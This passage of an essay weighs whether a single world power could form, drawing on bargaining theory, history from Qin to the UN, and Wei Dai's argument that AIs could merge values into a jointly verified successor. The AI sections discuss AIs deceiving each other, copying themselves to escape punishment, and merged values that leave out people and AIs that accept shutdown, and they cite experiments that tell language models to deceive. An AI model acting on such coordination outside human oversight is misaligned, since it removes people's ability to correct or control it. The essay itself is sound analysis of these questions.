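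A concession can shift the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a war followed that both sides would have preferred to avoid. A merger of values would require a far larger concession, since each side would give up everything it could fight with. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's analysis to the race for advanced AI and emphasizes how hard it is to make believable promises.

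### The ten-sided die

Rivals may also fight because they can't divide what they both want, such as a throne. Fearon found this explanation less convincing, because rivals can usually pay each other, trade concessions on other matters or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are really another commitment problem. Two princes who can't share a throne would both be better off drawing lots than fighting a war with the same odds, as long as the loser accepted the result.

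Dai gave an example of why the loser might not accept the result. Country A would win a war against country B with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They agree to roll a ten-sided die instead. If it lands on 1 to 9, B submits to A. If it lands on 10, B stays independent. Each country has the same chance as in a war and saves $1 trillion.

But A still has its army if it loses the roll. If it then attacks anyway, its total chance of taking over B is

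0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

B's chance of staying independent has fallen from one in ten to one in a hundred. The roll spares B the cost of a war nine times out of ten, but B should still refuse it if it values independence at more than $10 trillion. A has good reason to attack after losing, because the war would have the same cost and the same odds as before the roll. So if B believed A's threat to fight, it shouldn't believe A's promise not to fight afterwards. A Mafia family that loses one contract can hope to win the next, and may have to answer to the other families if it cheats, but a country that can conquer its only rival has neither reason to keep its word.

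B could instead submit without a roll, in return for compensation. Suppose B values its independence at $20 trillion. Fighting is then worth $1 trillion to B (10% of $20 trillion, minus the war's $1 trillion cost), so B should accept any larger payment that it can keep. But once A rules B, A can seize everything B owns, including the payment. Paying in advance doesn't help, because A will soon control B's banks. B could hide the money abroad only if some country remained outside A's reach, and under a singleton none would.

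Hanson wrote that every side can expect more from compromise than from all-out conflict. Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that some people have an advantage in conflict, and that one willing combatant is enough to start a fight. An advantage in fighting doesn't by itself rule out compromise, since the stronger side can demand better terms. Caplan's second point is harder to answer, because either side can end a compromise alone.

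### Building a successor together

Dai thought that AIs might not have to rely on promises. In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he predicted that they would probably be able to coordinate much more easily than people, for example by merging their utility functions. If A and B were AIs, they could build a joint successor of the kind he had described in 2008, check its design and give it both their armies. A could not then break the agreement because it would have no army, and the successor would not want to break it.

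The handover would still be dangerous, because if B gave up its army an hour before A did, A could take everything. The two could hand over their forces in small, matching steps, but each would need to know that the other had not kept any forces back.

Hanson had hoped that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots, as retirees do in a foreign country, if the robots kept the peace with one another under the same laws that protected people's property. Dai replied that AIs that could merge would not need laws among themselves. An AI that let people shut it down or change it would also have trouble merging with one that didn't. The merged values might therefore leave out ordinary people and the AIs most responsive to them.

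One objection to Dai's prediction is that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine. A neural network's goals may be spread through millions of numbers and hard to separate from everything else it does. Dai answered that two AIs could merge without writing their goals down as formulas, by isolating the parts of each network that rate outcomes and building a successor to maximise a weighted average of the two ratings. He conceded that they would probably have to understand those parts to agree on the weights, since the two ratings would be on different scales. He expected AIs that couldn't separate out their goals to lose to equally capable AIs that could merge. He added that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate over the values of a successor.

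Other critics doubted that AIs could trust the code they showed each other. An AI might disclose only the code that would persuade its partner to cooperate, or run a different program from the one it disclosed. Dai agreed that very intelligent AIs would be superb at cheating people, but expected them to be equally good at catching each other cheating. Nobody knows whether the ability to cheat or the ability to detect cheating would grow faster. If the AIs built a successor from scratch, they would not have to check each other's existing programs, but they would still have to verify the tools and chips they used to build it.

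People are also easier to punish than software. The police can find a person who breaks an agreement, while a program might copy itself to computers around the world. Dai answered that designers or competition would eventually explore a far wider range of minds than biological evolution has. He argued that some of those minds would be much better than people at making reliable agreements, which would give them an advantage over the rest. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, objected that cooperation often loses to free-riding, since a cheat gets the benefits without contributing. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with some means of ensuring that it was mutual. His reply depends on such a means existing, which his critics doubted.

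Even if agreements could be perfectly enforced, the parties would still argue over their shares. Dai thought this was usually a smaller problem than enforcement. Large companies lose a great deal to idleness, monitoring and office politics because nobody can enforce an agreement to prevent these losses. He suggested that AIs able to examine their own utility functions could also use formal bargaining rules more easily than people can, though they would still have to agree on a rule.

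Barnett accepted that some AIs would eventually coordinate much better than people, but he expected this ability to grow gradually. He thought people would see AIs combining into larger agents and could step in before the harm became extreme. He also thought people would probably hand over control of the world while AIs were only modestly better than humans at coordinating. A defender of the merger argument pointed out that gradual improvement could still end in one merged agent. Gradual improvement would also leave more time for one party to win outright before merging became possible.

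### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to test parts of this debate with language models. One line of work uses games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. A simple program might cooperate only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but it will refuse to cooperate with a program that behaves identically if that program's code has one extra space. In a 2013 open tournament, the top three entries ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

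Language models are much better at reading such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time, or 84% after a tool had scrambled all the names in the code. An error rate of one in eight might be tolerable in a market with thousands of small deals, but it would be alarming in a single deal over the future of the world, especially if the other side had designed its program to mislead.

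Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximise their own score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceivers didn't score much better than their opponents. In a simulation where the more successful types spread, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the score-maximising type always took over. The players disclosed their code but could rewrite it after every ten rounds, so it committed them only briefly.

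Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaced programs with instructions in plain English. One player reads the other's instructions, then either splits a sum equally or keeps all of it. A language model reads both sets of instructions and applies them. Among nine strategies, the best shared only with those that would share with it. Always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last. The rules favoured sharing, because a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. The model also carried out every strategy as written, so no player could go back on a promise to share.

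Agreements with an outside enforcer also help. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off, then added various ways of supporting cooperation. In the table, 0% is what the players would earn if all acted selfishly, and 100% is what they would earn if all cooperated. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which the more successful models replaced the others.

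| Arrangement | Mixed group of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| One game, no help | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their past behaviour visible | 32% | Not tested |
| New partners, with their past partners' behaviour visible too | 23% | Not tested |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| A contract with enforced payments | 80% | 100% |

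Tewolde and colleagues proved that rational players can cooperate fully under any of these arrangements, if games with no fixed end are likely enough to continue and players know enough about the past. The models came much closer to full cooperation under some arrangements than others. Repeated games supported cooperation well without an enforcer, but they depend on the players meeting again. A party that loses its army in the first round of a contest for the world gets no second round, which is the gunslingers' problem. Mediators and contracts avoid this problem only because the experiment's software carries them out.

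Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether players kept their promises to each other. Two copies of the same model crossed a small board of coloured squares, paying for each square with a chip of its colour. Each began with chips of mostly one colour, so it often needed the other's help, and the two could promise to pay for each other's future moves. Across six models and 80 boards, players failed to make 32% of the promised payments, either deliberately or because they had run out of chips. Together they earned 77% of the maximum possible score, compared with 89% when they could negotiate a contract that software enforced.

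The contracts mainly helped the weaker player. On boards where only one player could finish alone, an enforced contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Wyse and colleagues suggested that the stronger player often failed to see how to use its advantage. This result is encouraging for weaker players only if more capable models don't learn to bargain harder. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 79% of the time with a contract written as code, 61% with no contract and only 46% with a contract in ordinary language. Players with an ordinary-language contract tended to assume that it covered everything they needed, and stopped making the other trades that would have let them finish.

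These experiments leave out the threat in Dai's example. No player could seize the other's winnings after the game, attack the judge or use its gains from one round to conquer its partner in the next. The results suggest that language models can write and use binding agreements when a third party enforces them. Founders of a singleton would have no such enforcer, so they would have to find another way to bind the strongest among them, as states joining a federation do.

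### How soon the parties would need to bind themselves

A harder test would let the stronger player grow stronger each round and give it chances to rob the weaker player or tamper with the judge. Researchers could also have two rival teams build a successor together, with one team secretly trying to plant a goal of its own and the other trying to find it. Merging would look much more practical if the second team reliably found the goal, even against more capable opponents, but a weaker party would be foolish to hand over its army if planted goals often went unnoticed.

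The checks would also have to work soon enough. In the example where A's chance of winning rises from 60% to 95%, suppose it rises steadily over the ten years. Suppose also that the factions will merge as soon as they can verify a successor, and will use Nash's rule to divide everything the world produces from then on. Even if A lets B have everything produced before the merger, B is better off waiting than attacking only if verification is less than about two years away.

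A could get more time by giving up part of its growing advantage, for example by putting new weapons or computer chips under joint guard. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. A would have to do this while B could still hurt it. Once A could win with almost no loss to itself, it would have little to gain from a merger, however well the checks worked.

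## How large states formed, by conquest and by union

States have been merging with and conquering one another for 5,000 years, though they can't inspect one another's intentions the way Dai's AIs might inspect a joint successor. Bostrom partly based his singleton hypothesis on this trend towards larger units. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, estimated that between about 3000 BC and 1995 the "effective number" of polities (independent political units, from villages to empires) fell from close to a million to 24 by land area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population. If both declines continued at their average rates, the world would become a single polity around the year 4000.

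The effective number of polities gives large polities more weight than small ones. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each polity's share of the total. Ten equal polities have an effective number of 10. Four polities with shares of 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% have an effective number of 3, because the squares add up to about 0.333. Factions A and B, with 60 and 40 units, would have an effective number of about 1.9. The measure suits ancient history because very small polities hardly affect it, so historians can estimate it without knowing how many villages there were. It differs from the number of countries, which was about 200 in 1995.

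The decline came partly in jumps. One followed the first Egyptian kingdoms, around 3000 BC. Another came around 600 BC, as Persian kings learned to give provincial governors real power without losing control of them. Taagepera was less sure of a third, around AD 1600, which he attributed to technologies such as the compass and later the telegraph. On average, the number by area halved about every 365 years and the number by population about every 870 years. The two trend lines reach 1 around the years 3800 and 4300. They should reach 1 at the same time, since a state that held all the land would also hold all the people. When the lines are adjusted slightly to meet this condition, they reach 1 in 3982.

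### How much the trend can bear

Taagepera measured most of the areas on maps in historical atlases. In *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), he told readers to expect errors of about 10%, but some seem to be larger. Manning (2020), in *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires*, added up the modern countries that the Persian empire once covered and got 6.9 million square kilometres, compared with Taagepera's 5.5 million. Taagepera also credited the Medes, who lived in what is now Iran, with an empire of 3 million square kilometres in 600 BC, but Manning reports that most specialists now doubt it existed. Even without the Medes, there is still a jump in size, because by 500 BC Persia was about five times as large as any state Taagepera recorded before 650 BC.

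Taagepera's estimate of the number of polities before the first states is less certain, because no map shows them. He assumed that each family, tribe or village controlled about 100 square kilometres, which gave roughly a million polities.

The population figures raise a more serious problem for the forecast. The effective number by population had fallen to about 5 by AD 100, when Rome and Han China were both near their height. It was about 5 again after 1800, and by 1995 it had risen to 15. Most of the decline therefore happened in antiquity, and a line drawn through all 5,000 years obscures the lack of any lasting fall in the nearly two millennia since. This series is the more relevant one for judging how many people live under one government.

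Decolonisation complicates the trend in land area too. The effective number by area was lowest in 1925, at 9, when the British empire covered about a quarter of the world's land. It rose to 19 by 1990 and to 24 after the Soviet Union broke up. Part of this rise comes from Taagepera's decision to count Canada and Australia as British until 1945, although both had governed themselves for decades. Counting them separately would raise the 1925 figure to about 15.

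Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer and colleagues, in *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, argue that decolonisation has partly masked a continuing trend. They note that each leading power has been larger than the last, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans, and that international organisations have multiplied. But neither a leading power nor an international organisation is a singleton. Their evidence shows that political influence now extends over greater distances, which is compatible with the world staying divided.

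Taagepera added that further growth might be harder. Past empires often set size records by claiming deserts, steppe and tundra that nobody could easily defend. Apart from Antarctica, no such land remains unclaimed, so the next state to set a record will have to take land from other states or persuade them to join.

He warned against treating the extrapolation as a prediction. Raoul Naroll had earlier estimated a 50% chance of a world state by 2200, partly because he assumed that there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union. Extrapolating the trend also can't account for a sudden breakthrough of the kind Bostrom had in mind.

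### Conquerors from the edge

A few large jumps account for much of the growth in the size of states. Inoue, Álvarez and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing World-Systems*, found 21 "upsweeps" since the early Bronze Age, each a case where a region's largest state became at least a third larger than the average of the three previous peaks. Ten were probably caused by conquerors from the semiperiphery, meaning younger states on the edge of a rich, long-settled centre. Conquerors from further out caused another three. The best known of these are the Mongols, who were herders. Most of the other upsweeps began inside the old centres, such as when a new faction took over an existing state.

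Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2017), in *Power and Size*, compared 22 upsweeps with 59 smaller, less studied rises. They summarised the earlier findings more cautiously, linking outsiders to about half of the large increases in the size of states and cities.

Inoue and colleagues collected several explanations for the outsiders' success. A state on the edge has no enemy behind it and can concentrate its army on one front. Danger from a foreign culture may bind its people together, as in Turchin and Gavrilets's theory of competition between groups. Such a state has also invested less in old institutions and may have poorer land, so it has more to gain from taking risks. The Aztecs fit all these explanations. They arrived in the Valley of Mexico as wandering hunters, settled on an unoccupied island, hired themselves out as soldiers, and then conquered the older states one by one, beginning with the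 weak and unpopular ones.

These counts are weak evidence of how likely any particular outsider was to succeed. Suppose nine tenths of a region's states lay on its edges. If edge states caused half of the upsweeps, each would have been only a ninth as likely as a central state to cause one. To measure any advantage edge states had, researchers would also have to count those that attacked and lost. The group that classified the conquerors had also proposed the theory, and it had very little evidence for the earliest cases.

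After a conquest, either the conquerors' beliefs or those of the conquered can prevail. Arab armies spread their religion, and in many places their language, across much of the older world they conquered. The Manchus, who took Beijing in 1644, made Chinese men wear their hair in the Manchu style but kept the Confucian examinations for officials. The Aztecs claimed descent from the Toltecs, who had ruled the region earlier, and so presented their conquest as a restoration.

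A conqueror who needs local officials may have to leave local customs alone, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Arabs also relied on Greek- and Persian-speaking clerks at first. The Arabs had a religion that anyone could join and that gave converts advantages, whereas the Manchus tried to remain a separate people.

### Why states disappear, and why some merge

According to Fazal's *State Death* (2007), half of the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist, but states have rarely disappeared since 1945. Fazal attributes this pattern largely to geography and a growing norm against conquest. Her earlier article, *State Death in the International System* (2004), found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were much more likely to die than other states, after allowing for power and alliances. A state's own power made surprisingly little difference to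 its survival.

A buffer state between two rivals is in danger because neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so each fears that the other will take it first. This is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described. Poland disappeared in this way between 1772 and 1795, when Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves.

If the norm against conquest holds, a world government would have to come mainly from voluntary union. But the norm has lasted only a few generations, and it has depended on powers willing to punish a conqueror, so it would give little protection against a state strong enough to ignore all those powers.

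The political scientist William Riker set out the classic theory of voluntary union in *Federalism* (1964). He defined a federation as having two levels of government that rule the same people, each able to decide some matters alone. Riker saw it as a bargain between politicians. Those who propose it want to control more territory, usually to meet a military threat or prepare for one, but are unable or unwilling to conquer it. Those who accept give up some independence in return for protection or a share of the gains. Riker thought every federation he examined began with such a bargain.

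*Uniting States* (Parent 2011) describes unions as balancing coalitions of last resort. States facing a strong enemy would normally prefer an alliance, because they can leave it. On Parent's account, they merge only if the threat is severe, has no end in sight and falls on them about equally. Under Nash's bargaining rule, a state in much greater danger than its partner would have to accept worse terms, which may be why equal danger matters.

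A state can join a union by consent and still have the other side's institutions replace its own almost entirely. This happened to Syria when it formed the United Arab Republic with Egypt in 1958, a case that *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union* (Schwartz, 2019) criticises Parent for leaving out. Syrian officers who feared their rivals at home flew to Cairo and asked for a union. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, agreed on condition that Syria dissolve its political parties and submit to a single government, which he would lead. Syrian officers took their country out of the union in 1961.

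Theories of this kind are also hard to test. Nearly every state faces some threat, so a historian who looks for one behind a union will usually find it. The better test is whether threatened states merge more often than safe ones, and most threatened states have never merged with another state.

### Qin's conquest and the Han reversal

In the fourth century BC, Qin was one of several warring kingdoms in China, on their western edge. Its minister Shang Yang reorganised it for war. He gave rank and land to soldiers of any birth who killed enemies, registered households for tax and conscription, and held neighbours liable for one another's crimes. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered its six remaining rivals.

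The king of Qin, who now called himself the First Emperor, did not need to bargain. He abolished the other kingdoms and divided the country into provinces under officials he could dismiss. He imposed a common script, currency and system of weights and measures. In 213 BC, according to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, the emperor ordered his subjects to surrender the histories of the other kingdoms and many of the old classics for burning.

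The Qin emperor died in 210 BC. Sima Qian wrote that the first revolt began the next year among conscripts whom heavy rain had delayed. They expected to be executed for arriving late, so they had nothing to lose by rebelling. Qin fell within three years, and the winner of the civil war that followed founded the Han dynasty.

The Han rulers kept much of what Qin had built, including its script, many of its laws and its provinces in the west. In the east they set up subordinate kingdoms, mostly under relatives, but they drastically reduced the kings' power after seven of them rebelled in 154 BC. But the Han rulers did not keep Qin's controls on ideas. They lifted its ban on books in 191 BC, and in 136 BC Emperor Wu reserved the official posts for scholars to experts in five classics associated with Confucius, who came from Lu, a small state that one of Qin's rivals had absorbed before Qin conquered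 them all. Within a century of that conquest, the Han rulers were using Qin's administration and having officials teach the ideas that Qin had tried to suppress.

The reversal was not complete. Han officials quoted Confucius, but the state they ran still resembled the one Shang Yang had shaped. A later Han emperor is said to have scolded his son for trusting Confucian scholars too much, and to have told him that the dynasty had always combined persuasion with force.

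This suggests that a conqueror's institutions may outlast its creed, because later rulers can use them for their own ends. Provinces and a common script are useful to governments of almost any creed. But Qin could not keep its creed in force because its soldiers could rebel. A singleton with the obedient machines that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar feared might not have that weakness.

### The American bargain of 1787

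Under their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, the 13 American states each had one vote in a Congress that could not tax. Britain still held forts on American soil and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American trade, so the states faced the kind of outside threat that Riker's theory requires. A tax revolt in Massachusetts in 1786–87 also frightened many of their leaders.

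At the convention in Philadelphia, the large states wanted representation by population and the small ones wanted to keep their equal votes. They settled on seats in the House of Representatives allotted by population and a Senate with two members for each state. In 1790 Virginia had about 12 times as many people as Delaware but the same number of senators. The small states also secured an unusually strong lock-in, a rule that no state could lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. California now has nearly 70 times as many people as Wyoming, and each still has two senators.

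The states bargained on behalf of their free citizens, mainly propertied white men. Southern delegates insisted on counting enslaved people towards their states' seats in the House, although those people could not vote, and the convention agreed to count three fifths of them. In 1790 South Carolina had about 142,000 free inhabitants and 107,000 enslaved ones, so it counted as having about 206,000, which gave its free inhabitants about 45% more weight than if only they had been counted. The convention also protected the import of slaves until 1808 and required free states to return those who escaped. People who cannot block a bargain may do worse than receive no weight in it, because others can use their numbers to gain weight for themselves.

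Even among the states, the union did not rest entirely on consent. The Articles required all 13 to agree to any amendment, but the convention declared that its constitution would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had accepted it. Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates, ratified only in 1790, by two votes, days after the Senate had voted to cut off its trade.

The union let the American states keep many of their own values. Each state kept its own laws on property, marriage and crime. The First Amendment stopped Congress from establishing a national church, but Massachusetts continued to support its churches with taxes until 1833. The founders could agree on a common army and currency partly because they didn't have to agree on religion.

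They had no such way out over slavery once the country expanded, because every new state would tip the balance in the Senate. Eleven southern states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861. The northern states defeated them in a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers, then abolished slavery throughout the country. Congress made most of the defeated states ratify the Fourteenth Amendment, which guaranteed equal protection of the laws, before it would seat their members again. A union that had begun as a compromise adopted one side's answer to the question that divided it most. The stronger side also settled whether a state could leave, which the original agreement had left unclear.

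### Germany in 1871, and why Italy was different

Germany's unification combined conquest with negotiation. In 1866 Prussia defeated Austria and annexed Hanover and several smaller states that had taken Austria's side. It then formed a federation with the remaining northern states. The southern states joined during the war with France in 1870–71. Prussia's chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, promised secret payments to the king of Bavaria, who then signed a letter Bismarck had drafted inviting Prussia's king to become German emperor.

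Prussia had about 60% of the new empire's people but only 17 of the 58 votes in the Federal Council, where the state governments voted on laws. Fourteen votes could block a change to the constitution, so Prussia could block one alone. Bavaria, with six votes, and Saxony and Württemberg, with four each, could also block one by voting together.

| | Votes in the Federal Council | Share of votes | Able to block a constitutional change alone? |
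|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 17 | 29% | Yes |
| Bavaria | 6 | 10% | No |
| Saxony | 4 | 7% | No |
| Württemberg | 4 | 7% | No |
| The other 21 states together | 27 | 47% | No single state could |

Prussia's share of the votes understates its power. Prussia's king was always the emperor, commanded the army in wartime and appointed the chancellor, who was usually also Prussia's prime minister. Prussia could veto changes to existing military arrangements, and many small northern states followed its lead. A veto is especially valuable to a party that wrote the original terms, since it only has to prevent change. Prussia could therefore give the other states a generous share of the votes without giving up much power.

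The other states still kept considerable autonomy. Bavaria ran its own railways and postal service and commanded its own army in peacetime. When the empire introduced a single civil code in 1900, its drafters drew on several legal traditions instead of extending Prussia's code to everyone. Bismarck was less accommodating toward the Catholic Church. He tried to bring it under state control during the 1870s, but Catholic voters resisted and he abandoned most of the campaign.

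Italy unified at about the same time under the kingdom of Piedmont, which had only about a fifth of the peninsula's people. Piedmont extended its own constitution of 1848 to the whole country and governed through prefects it appointed, although a leader with so small a share of the population might have been expected to make more concessions. Its king remained Victor Emmanuel II rather than becoming Victor Emmanuel I of Italy.

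The political scientist Daniel Ziblatt argued in *Structuring the State* (2006) that this contrast depended more on the states that joined than on the strength of the one that led. Most of the German states had constitutions, parliaments and officials able to collect taxes and keep order, so Prussia could bargain with their governments and leave them to run their own territories. Most of the Italian states outside Piedmont were poorly administered and had little support, and several collapsed as unification began. Leading politicians in Piedmont had been sympathetic to federalism but found no effective governments to share power with.

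On this account, a weaker party keeps its laws if it can still govern when the bargain takes effect. Hanover had a capable administration, but Prussia annexed it after it chose the losing side in 1866. Competent government made a state worth keeping as a partner, but the state also had to avoid giving the stronger power a reason to abolish it. The comparison covers only two countries, so other differences between them, such as Germany's long experience of confederation, could also explain the result.

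### The European Union as an incomplete union

The European Union began in 1951, when France, West Germany, Italy and three smaller countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. They did this partly to make another war between France and Germany impractical. This resembles the joint guard on weapons that might reassure a weaker faction, because each side gave up sole control of materials it would need to attack.

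The EU now has 27 members and far more extensive common laws, which take priority over conflicting national laws. But it has no army, its budget is only about 1% of its members' income, and any member may leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

The EU's voting rules are a compromise between counting countries and counting people. Most laws need support from 55% of the member governments, representing at least 65% of the population. Germany has nearly a fifth of the people but can't block one of these laws without at least three other countries. Taxation, most foreign policy and changes to the treaties require unanimity, which gives Malta the same veto as Germany. No member is as dominant as Prussia was, and the terms are correspondingly more equal.

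Even in a union that every member enters freely, those who write the first rules have an advantage over those who join later. A new member of the European Union must accept its existing laws, apart from any temporary exceptions it can negotiate. When the United Kingdom joined what was then the European Community in 1973, it had to accept an agricultural policy that suited France much better. It won a partial refund of its contributions in 1984, when, as a member, it could hold up other business.

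The EU also requires its members to respect democracy, human rights and the rule of law, but this has been hard to enforce once a country has joined. To suspend a member's vote, all the others must first agree that it is seriously and persistently violating these values. For several years Poland and Hungary, both under investigation, promised to protect each other. A founder who wants shared values to last would have to prevent offenders from vetoing each other's punishment, without letting the majority punish any member it dislikes.

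Theories based on outside threats can partly explain why the union stopped where it did. The Soviet Union gave western Europe a common enemy, but an alliance with the United States offered protection without a merger. In 1954 the French parliament rejected a plan for a common European army. Parent's claim that union is a last resort fits this case well.

### From regional unions to a world state

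All these unions had powerful neighbours, which a world state would lack. Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2010), in *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, noted that almost all past states dealt with independent neighbours, even the so-called universal empires. They didn't think this made a world state impossible. Population pressure, class conflict and financial crises have also helped create states, and the danger of war between the remaining powers might be reason enough to unite. But if Riker and Parent are right that unions usually need a common enemy, the last merger, the one that formed a world state, would be the hardest.

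Chase-Dunn and Inoue compared forming a world state to forming the first states. People in at least six regions had to invent the state without a nearby example, while most later states could copy institutions from their neighbours. The founders of a world state could borrow from federations and empires, but they wouldn't know which of those institutions would still work on a larger scale or with no rivals.

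They also noted that modern Europe has been unusually resistant to conquest by a single power. Napoleon and twentieth-century Germany both tried to conquer it, and coalitions led by trading powers defeated them. In China, one state repeatedly absorbed most of the others. A world conqueror therefore looks likely if we generalize only from Qin, and almost impossible if we generalize only from modern Europe.

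The well-known cases also overrepresent unions that lasted. Parent included two that broke up: Gran Colombia, which covered much of northern South America and lasted about a decade, and the union of Sweden and Norway, which ended peacefully in 1905. Large conquests have often been brief as well. Taagepera found that the median large polity stayed above half its maximum size for only 130 years, and that this hadn't increased in 5,000 years. States have become much larger without lasting longer, so the historical record doesn't support the idea that size alone would lock in a singleton's values.

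The evidence about values is also skewed toward the winners. Historians know a good deal about what winners wanted because winners kept archives and commissioned histories. Qin burned histories that included the other kingdoms' accounts of themselves, and nobody can now say with confidence how much of what those kingdoms valued survived in the empire that replaced them.

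## What attempts at world government and global agreement show

No conqueror has ruled the whole world, so attempts to govern it have relied on agreement. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French writer, proposed that the princes of Europe form a permanent alliance, with a congress to judge their disputes. If a prince defied the congress, the others would make war on him at their common expense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the plan so rational that it would last forever if Europe tried it for one day. But he didn't expect the princes to adopt it voluntarily and feared that a revolution to impose it might immediately do more harm than the alliance would prevent over ages.

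Kant's ideal was a world republic, but he recommended a federation that would protect each state's freedom without having a state's power over its members. Thomas Hobbes had seen less need for a common power over states, because a state could protect its people's livelihoods even while it had enemies abroad. Great powers have little reason to create a body strong enough to restrain them, and a weaker body can't stop them from fighting each other.

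### A League that could bind Greece but not Italy

The League of Nations began work in 1920, after a war that had killed almost ten million people. Its members promised to respect one another's territory and to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of the League's rules. Military action was optional, and most major decisions had to be unanimous. Britain, France, Italy and Japan had permanent seats on its Council. The US Senate refused to ratify the treaty that created the League, so the United States, the world's largest economy, stayed out.

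In the 1920s the League held Greece to its rules but not Italy, a stronger state. In 1923 unknown gunmen killed an Italian general on Greek soil, and Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu. Greece appealed to the League, but Italy insisted on settling the matter through a conference of the wartime victors' ambassadors, which made Greece pay Italy 50 million lire. Two years later Greece invaded Bulgaria, a weaker state, after a border shooting. This time the League's Council demanded a withdrawal, and Greece obeyed and paid compensation.

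Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931. When the Assembly of the League of Nations condemned the occupation by 42 votes to 1, Japan left the League and kept Manchuria. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, about 50 members restricted trade with Italy but kept selling it oil, and Britain let Italian troopships through the Suez Canal. Britain and France hoped to keep Italy on their side against Germany. Italy annexed Ethiopia the following year, and the League lifted the sanctions two months later.

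The strongest victors had also shaped the League's principles. In 1919 Japan asked for a clause endorsing the equality of nations and just treatment of their nationals. The clause won 11 of the 17 votes in the drafting commission, but the chairman, American president Woodrow Wilson, ruled that it needed unanimity. Britain had opposed it, largely under pressure from Australia, which restricted Asian immigration.

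### The veto and the balance of power in 1945

The founders of the United Nations did not expect it to fight a great power. At San Francisco in 1945, smaller countries led by Australia tried to limit the veto that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed on at Yalta. Tom Connally, an American senator, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy, and the smaller countries gave way.

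The veto is a compromise weighted by power. A great power outside the organisation could refuse to obey other states and could protect its friends from them. With a veto, it can still do both as a member, so it gives up little by joining.

A method that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954 gives a rough measure of the resulting inequality. Suppose the Security Council's members declare their support for a resolution one at a time, in random order. A member's power is the share of possible orders in which its vote is the one that makes the resolution pass. The Council now has 15 members, and a resolution needs nine votes with none of the five permanent members against. Each permanent member casts the deciding vote in about 19.6% of the orders, and each of the other ten in about 0.19%, so a permanent member has roughly 105 times as much power. This overstates the gap somewhat,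 because the calculation counts a permanent member's abstention as a veto.

The UN Charter's 1945 distribution of voting power has been very hard to change. An amendment needs the approval of two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. In 1965 the Council gained four seats for non-permanent members, but India, with more than 1.4 billion people, still has no veto, while Britain and France each have one. Until 1971 the government in Taiwan held China's seat, although it had lost the mainland in 1949.

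The Council has never authorised force against a permanent member. It could back South Korea in 1950 only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings in protest at Taiwan's seat. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to obey the International Court of Justice, which had ruled against it in a case brought by Nicaragua. In 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. The General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5 but could not enforce its view.

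Defenders of the veto point out that it has kept the great powers in the United Nations. None of the five permanent members has ever left, whereas Japan, Germany and Italy all left the League of Nations. Without a veto, the Security Council might also have voted for war against a nuclear power.

### The world federalists

Many people in the 1940s thought the United Nations was too weak to survive the atomic bomb. Emery Reves argued in his bestseller *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945) that only law above the nations could end war, and Albert Einstein endorsed the book. In a Gallup poll of August 1946, 54% of Americans wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government that would control all countries' armed forces, including America's, and 24% opposed this.

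In 1947 five American groups merged to form the United World Federalists, which soon had more than 40,000 members. Two years later, 111 members of the House of Representatives, including future presidents John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution to make a world federation a fundamental objective of American foreign policy. Six states asked for a convention to amend the US Constitution so that the country could join one. In Paris, Garry Davis, a former American bomber pilot who had given up his citizenship, interrupted the UN General Assembly to demand a world government. By 1950 more than 750,000 people had registered as world citizens.

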